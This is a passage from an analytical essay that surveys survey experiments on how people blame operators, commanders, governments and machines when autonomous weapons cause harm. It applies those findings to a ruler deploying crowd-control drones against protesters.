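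In the last of these studies, blaming one party more led participants to blame the other less. This is the most encouraging result for a ruler who wants to shift blame to a machine. But the human and the machine in these stories acted independently, as two drivers do. If a ruler arms a machine and sends it into a crowd, people may think that he broke a norm by sending it. Dawtry and Callan's participants who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer only slightly less, with a correlation of −0.16.

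### The operator as a "moral crumple zone"

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the nearest human will take the blame for a failure he could hardly have prevented. She calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person takes the damage and protects the technology's reputation. An operator who has 20 seconds to approve each target marked by crowd-control software would be in this position. If the machine then injured a peaceful woman, the log would record his approval, but perhaps not the 400 other targets he had to check.

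Research on cars offers some support for Elish's idea. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents where a human driver and an intelligent car had both made mistakes. They blamed the human more. But the study doesn't quite test Elish's idea, because the driver had also made a mistake. A closer test would check whether people still blame a human who has only nominal control.

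The public may blame operators less as machines become more autonomous. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less the more autonomous the drone was. This makes sense if people think blame requires control.

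Dawtry and Callan did not find such a decline. Blame on the operator who deployed their armed robot averaged 4.90 when the robot was simple and 4.73 when it was sophisticated, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their sample could reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation, so it may have missed a modest decline. Participants blamed the operator far more than either robot, so autonomy may reduce the blame on an operator without coming close to removing it.

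### The commander

In Kneer and Christen's experiment, people held the commander, General Smith, more responsible for a war crime when the pilot was a robot than when the pilot was human, by 0.65 standard deviations. The increase was similar in all three countries. American and German participants did not clearly hold him responsible for the human pilot's crime, but they did for the robot's. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot (human or robot) and the commander together hardly changed, so participants seem to have assigned the commander most of the responsibility they did not assign to the robot.

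Participants held the general less responsible for the robot's crime than they held the human pilot for his own, so he was still better off than if he had dropped the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which found that superiors could evade punishment more when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. One would expect the opposite from the ratings of General Smith. Perhaps people are more willing to call a commander responsible on a questionnaire than to punish him for something a machine did.

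In Dawtry and Callan's study, participants blamed the officer about equally whether his robot was simple (5.03 on average) or advanced (5.02). This is compatible with Kneer and Christen's result, because their study replaced General Smith's human subordinate, who could take the blame, with a machine, whereas Dawtry and Callan's officer had a robot in both versions. If both results are right, a commander gets more blame when a machine replaces his men, and a more advanced machine does not reduce it.

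### The government

None of these experiments on weapons measured how much people blamed a government. The closest evidence again comes from cars. Dawtry and Callan cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, in which making a car autonomous increased blame for an accident most for the manufacturer and the government. People presumably blamed the government for allowing the car on the road. A ruler who uses an autonomous weapon does more than allow it, so he might be blamed more than a government that allows autonomous cars, but this is an inference from research on car accidents.

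Lima and colleagues found that people gave a lot of blame to both the designers and the users of a harmful AI system. A government that buys a weapon, chooses its settings and deploys it resembles both a designer and a user. Lima and colleagues also mention the concern that AI could become a "responsibility shield", taking blame that the people in charge deserve. In their experiment, a simple explanation of the system's decision did not reduce the blame placed on anyone. When the explanation showed that the system had discriminated by race or gender, people blamed its developers and users more, but did not blame the machine more. A ruler who publishes his drone's log to show that it followed its program could therefore be blamed more if the program turns out to have singled out an ethnic group.

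Calling a death an accident may help a ruler more. Inkstick describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments on civilian deaths. Support for using force was highest when the deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable and lowest when they were intentional. A first death from a software fault can pass for an accident, but a second death from the same fault is at least foreseeable. The experiments measured support for military force, not for a ruler, but people may well judge him the same way. Even if they accept that a death was an accident, a drone with the police crest probably ties him to the killing more closely than a militia would.

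### What people accept before anybody is hurt

A person can approve of autonomous weapons and still be furious with the government when one kills his neighbour. Surveys of attitudes to these weapons therefore do not predict blame, but they help show how much suspicion a government would face from the start.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". In every country the lowest-rated use was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of four only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

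Earlier surveys found more hostility. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch in which about 61 per cent of respondents worldwide opposed "killer robots". Opinion may have softened since, but the questions also differed. A defensive system aimed at enemy units is about the most acceptable autonomous weapon one could describe, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive one to meet more principled opposition.

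People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to accept its military uses, including the fully autonomous weapon. People who morally objected to letting machines decide about life and death were less likely to support that weapon, but this link was only about a quarter as strong. A government whose citizens are happy with AI at work and at home may therefore meet less resistance when it first buys armed machines.

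This acceptance depends heavily on whether people expect mistakes. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for an operation against insurgents. Most preferred the remote-controlled drone by default, but opinion shifted quickly towards the autonomous one if it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling people that military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths made no clear difference. This is surprising because about 53 per cent of opponents in a 2020 survey had complained that autonomous weapons would be unaccountable. People may not have believed the promise, or they may care more about whether the drone kills the wrong person than about who answers for it.

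Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, extended this work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed opinions in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

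This kind of support is fragile for a ruler, because one well-publicised mistake could destroy the belief it rests on. *Algorithmic Aversion?* also cites psychological research suggesting that people forgive errors by humans more readily than errors by machines. If a government wins support for its drones by calling them more accurate than policemen, people can later condemn the drones for failing to meet that standard.

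### From enemy soldiers to neighbours

All of this evidence comes from situations unlike a protest. The victims in the weapons experiments were surrendering enemy soldiers, a girl near a terrorist's house or other civilians in a military operation. Respondents had never met them and had no reason to fear being next. People who see a police drone kill a student from their own town may care much less about how autonomous the drone was. The uprisings in Tunisia and elsewhere suggest that people react most strongly when they can imagine themselves in the victim's place, and that is hard to do when reading a short story about a foreign war.

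Most respondents also live in democracies, where voters can punish a government without risking prison and are used to courts and inquiries that divide responsibility among several people. China is the only non-democracy in the surveys described here, and it appears only in those on attitudes. Chinese respondents' greater support for military AI may be genuine, but some may also have hesitated to criticise weapons their own army might buy. Neither survey asked them about police machines on Chinese streets.

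It is hard to guess how living under a dictator would change the results. Where one man appoints every general and police chief, people may blame him for whatever those appointees do, whether or not they use machines. People may also have learned to say that the tsar is good and his officials are wicked, which is safer than criticizing him. That story fits officials better than it fits a machine the ruler has proudly shown on television.

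Experiments also give people facts that a crowd would not have. Kneer and Christen's participants knew that the AI system had made its own decision, but someone standing under a drone cannot tell whether software or an operator in a control room released the canister. The government can then either say that the operator disobeyed his instructions and put him on trial, or say that nobody pressed the button and the software failed. Danaher similarly warned that owners and manufacturers could exploit the way people assign blame to shift it onto robots.

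Researchers could study the ruler's problem more directly by showing people a news report of a protester's death in their own country. The killer would be a policeman in one version, a remote-controlled drone in another and an autonomous drone in a third. Participants would separately rate how much they blamed the machine, the operator, the commander and the government, and say whether they would join a march. Half of them would then learn that the authorities had charged the policeman, charged the operator or withdrawn the drone. This matters because a ruler needs to know how much anger will remain after he responds.

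### When there is no rogue officer

When a human enforcer does the harm, the ruler has somebody to punish. Ben Ali had the inspector Faida Hamdi arrested, and Indonesia's police dismissed the commander of the vehicle that killed Affan Kurniawan. The ruler can then say that one bad officer broke the rules, which is often at least partly true because officers have private aims. Punishing the officer does not always work, and Ben Ali fell anyway, but it gives people who still trust the government a reason to stop protesting.

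Harm done by an autonomous machine is hard to blame on a rogue officer. The machine had no grudge or greed, so it probably did what its settings allowed, and those settings came from the government or its contractor. If people still want someone punished, as Danaher expects, the remaining candidates are engineers, commanders and ministers, who are fewer than ordinary police and closer to the ruler. Consistent with this, participants held General Smith more responsible when he sent a robot.

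In an invented example, 100 people are angry about a death. If a policeman caused it, 60 mainly blame him and 40 blame the ruler. Putting the policeman on trial satisfies half of the 60, so 70 people remain angry. If an autonomous drone caused it, 20 blame the drone and 80 blame the ruler. Withdrawing the drone satisfies half of the 20, so 90 remain angry. Seven drone killings would then leave as much anger as nine police killings, so the ruler is safer with drones only if they kill fewer than seven people for every nine the police would have killed. The example assumes that anger adds up steadily, but one death can start an uprising after dozens have drawn no public reaction.

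He may find other people to take the blame. A foreign supplier is convenient because it has no voters in the country and the public may already distrust it. He could also announce in advance that a named commander will answer for whatever the machines do. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* discusses Danaher's objections to such a rule. People may not think the commander deserves the punishment, the rule may discourage the development of useful robots, and it is hard to apply where several organisations share responsibility. Haiti's drone task force, which combines police with foreign contractors, would be an example of the last problem. A commander who knows he will answer for every fault also has a reason not to use the machines.

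The ruler's easiest solution may be to keep a human operator mainly to take the blame. A law requiring human oversight would give the ruler a respectable reason to do so. But Zwald and colleagues' results suggest that the public will blame the operator less if it learns how little he controlled. The operator therefore has good reason to keep records of his instructions and of how long he had for each decision, and to publish them if the police arrest him.
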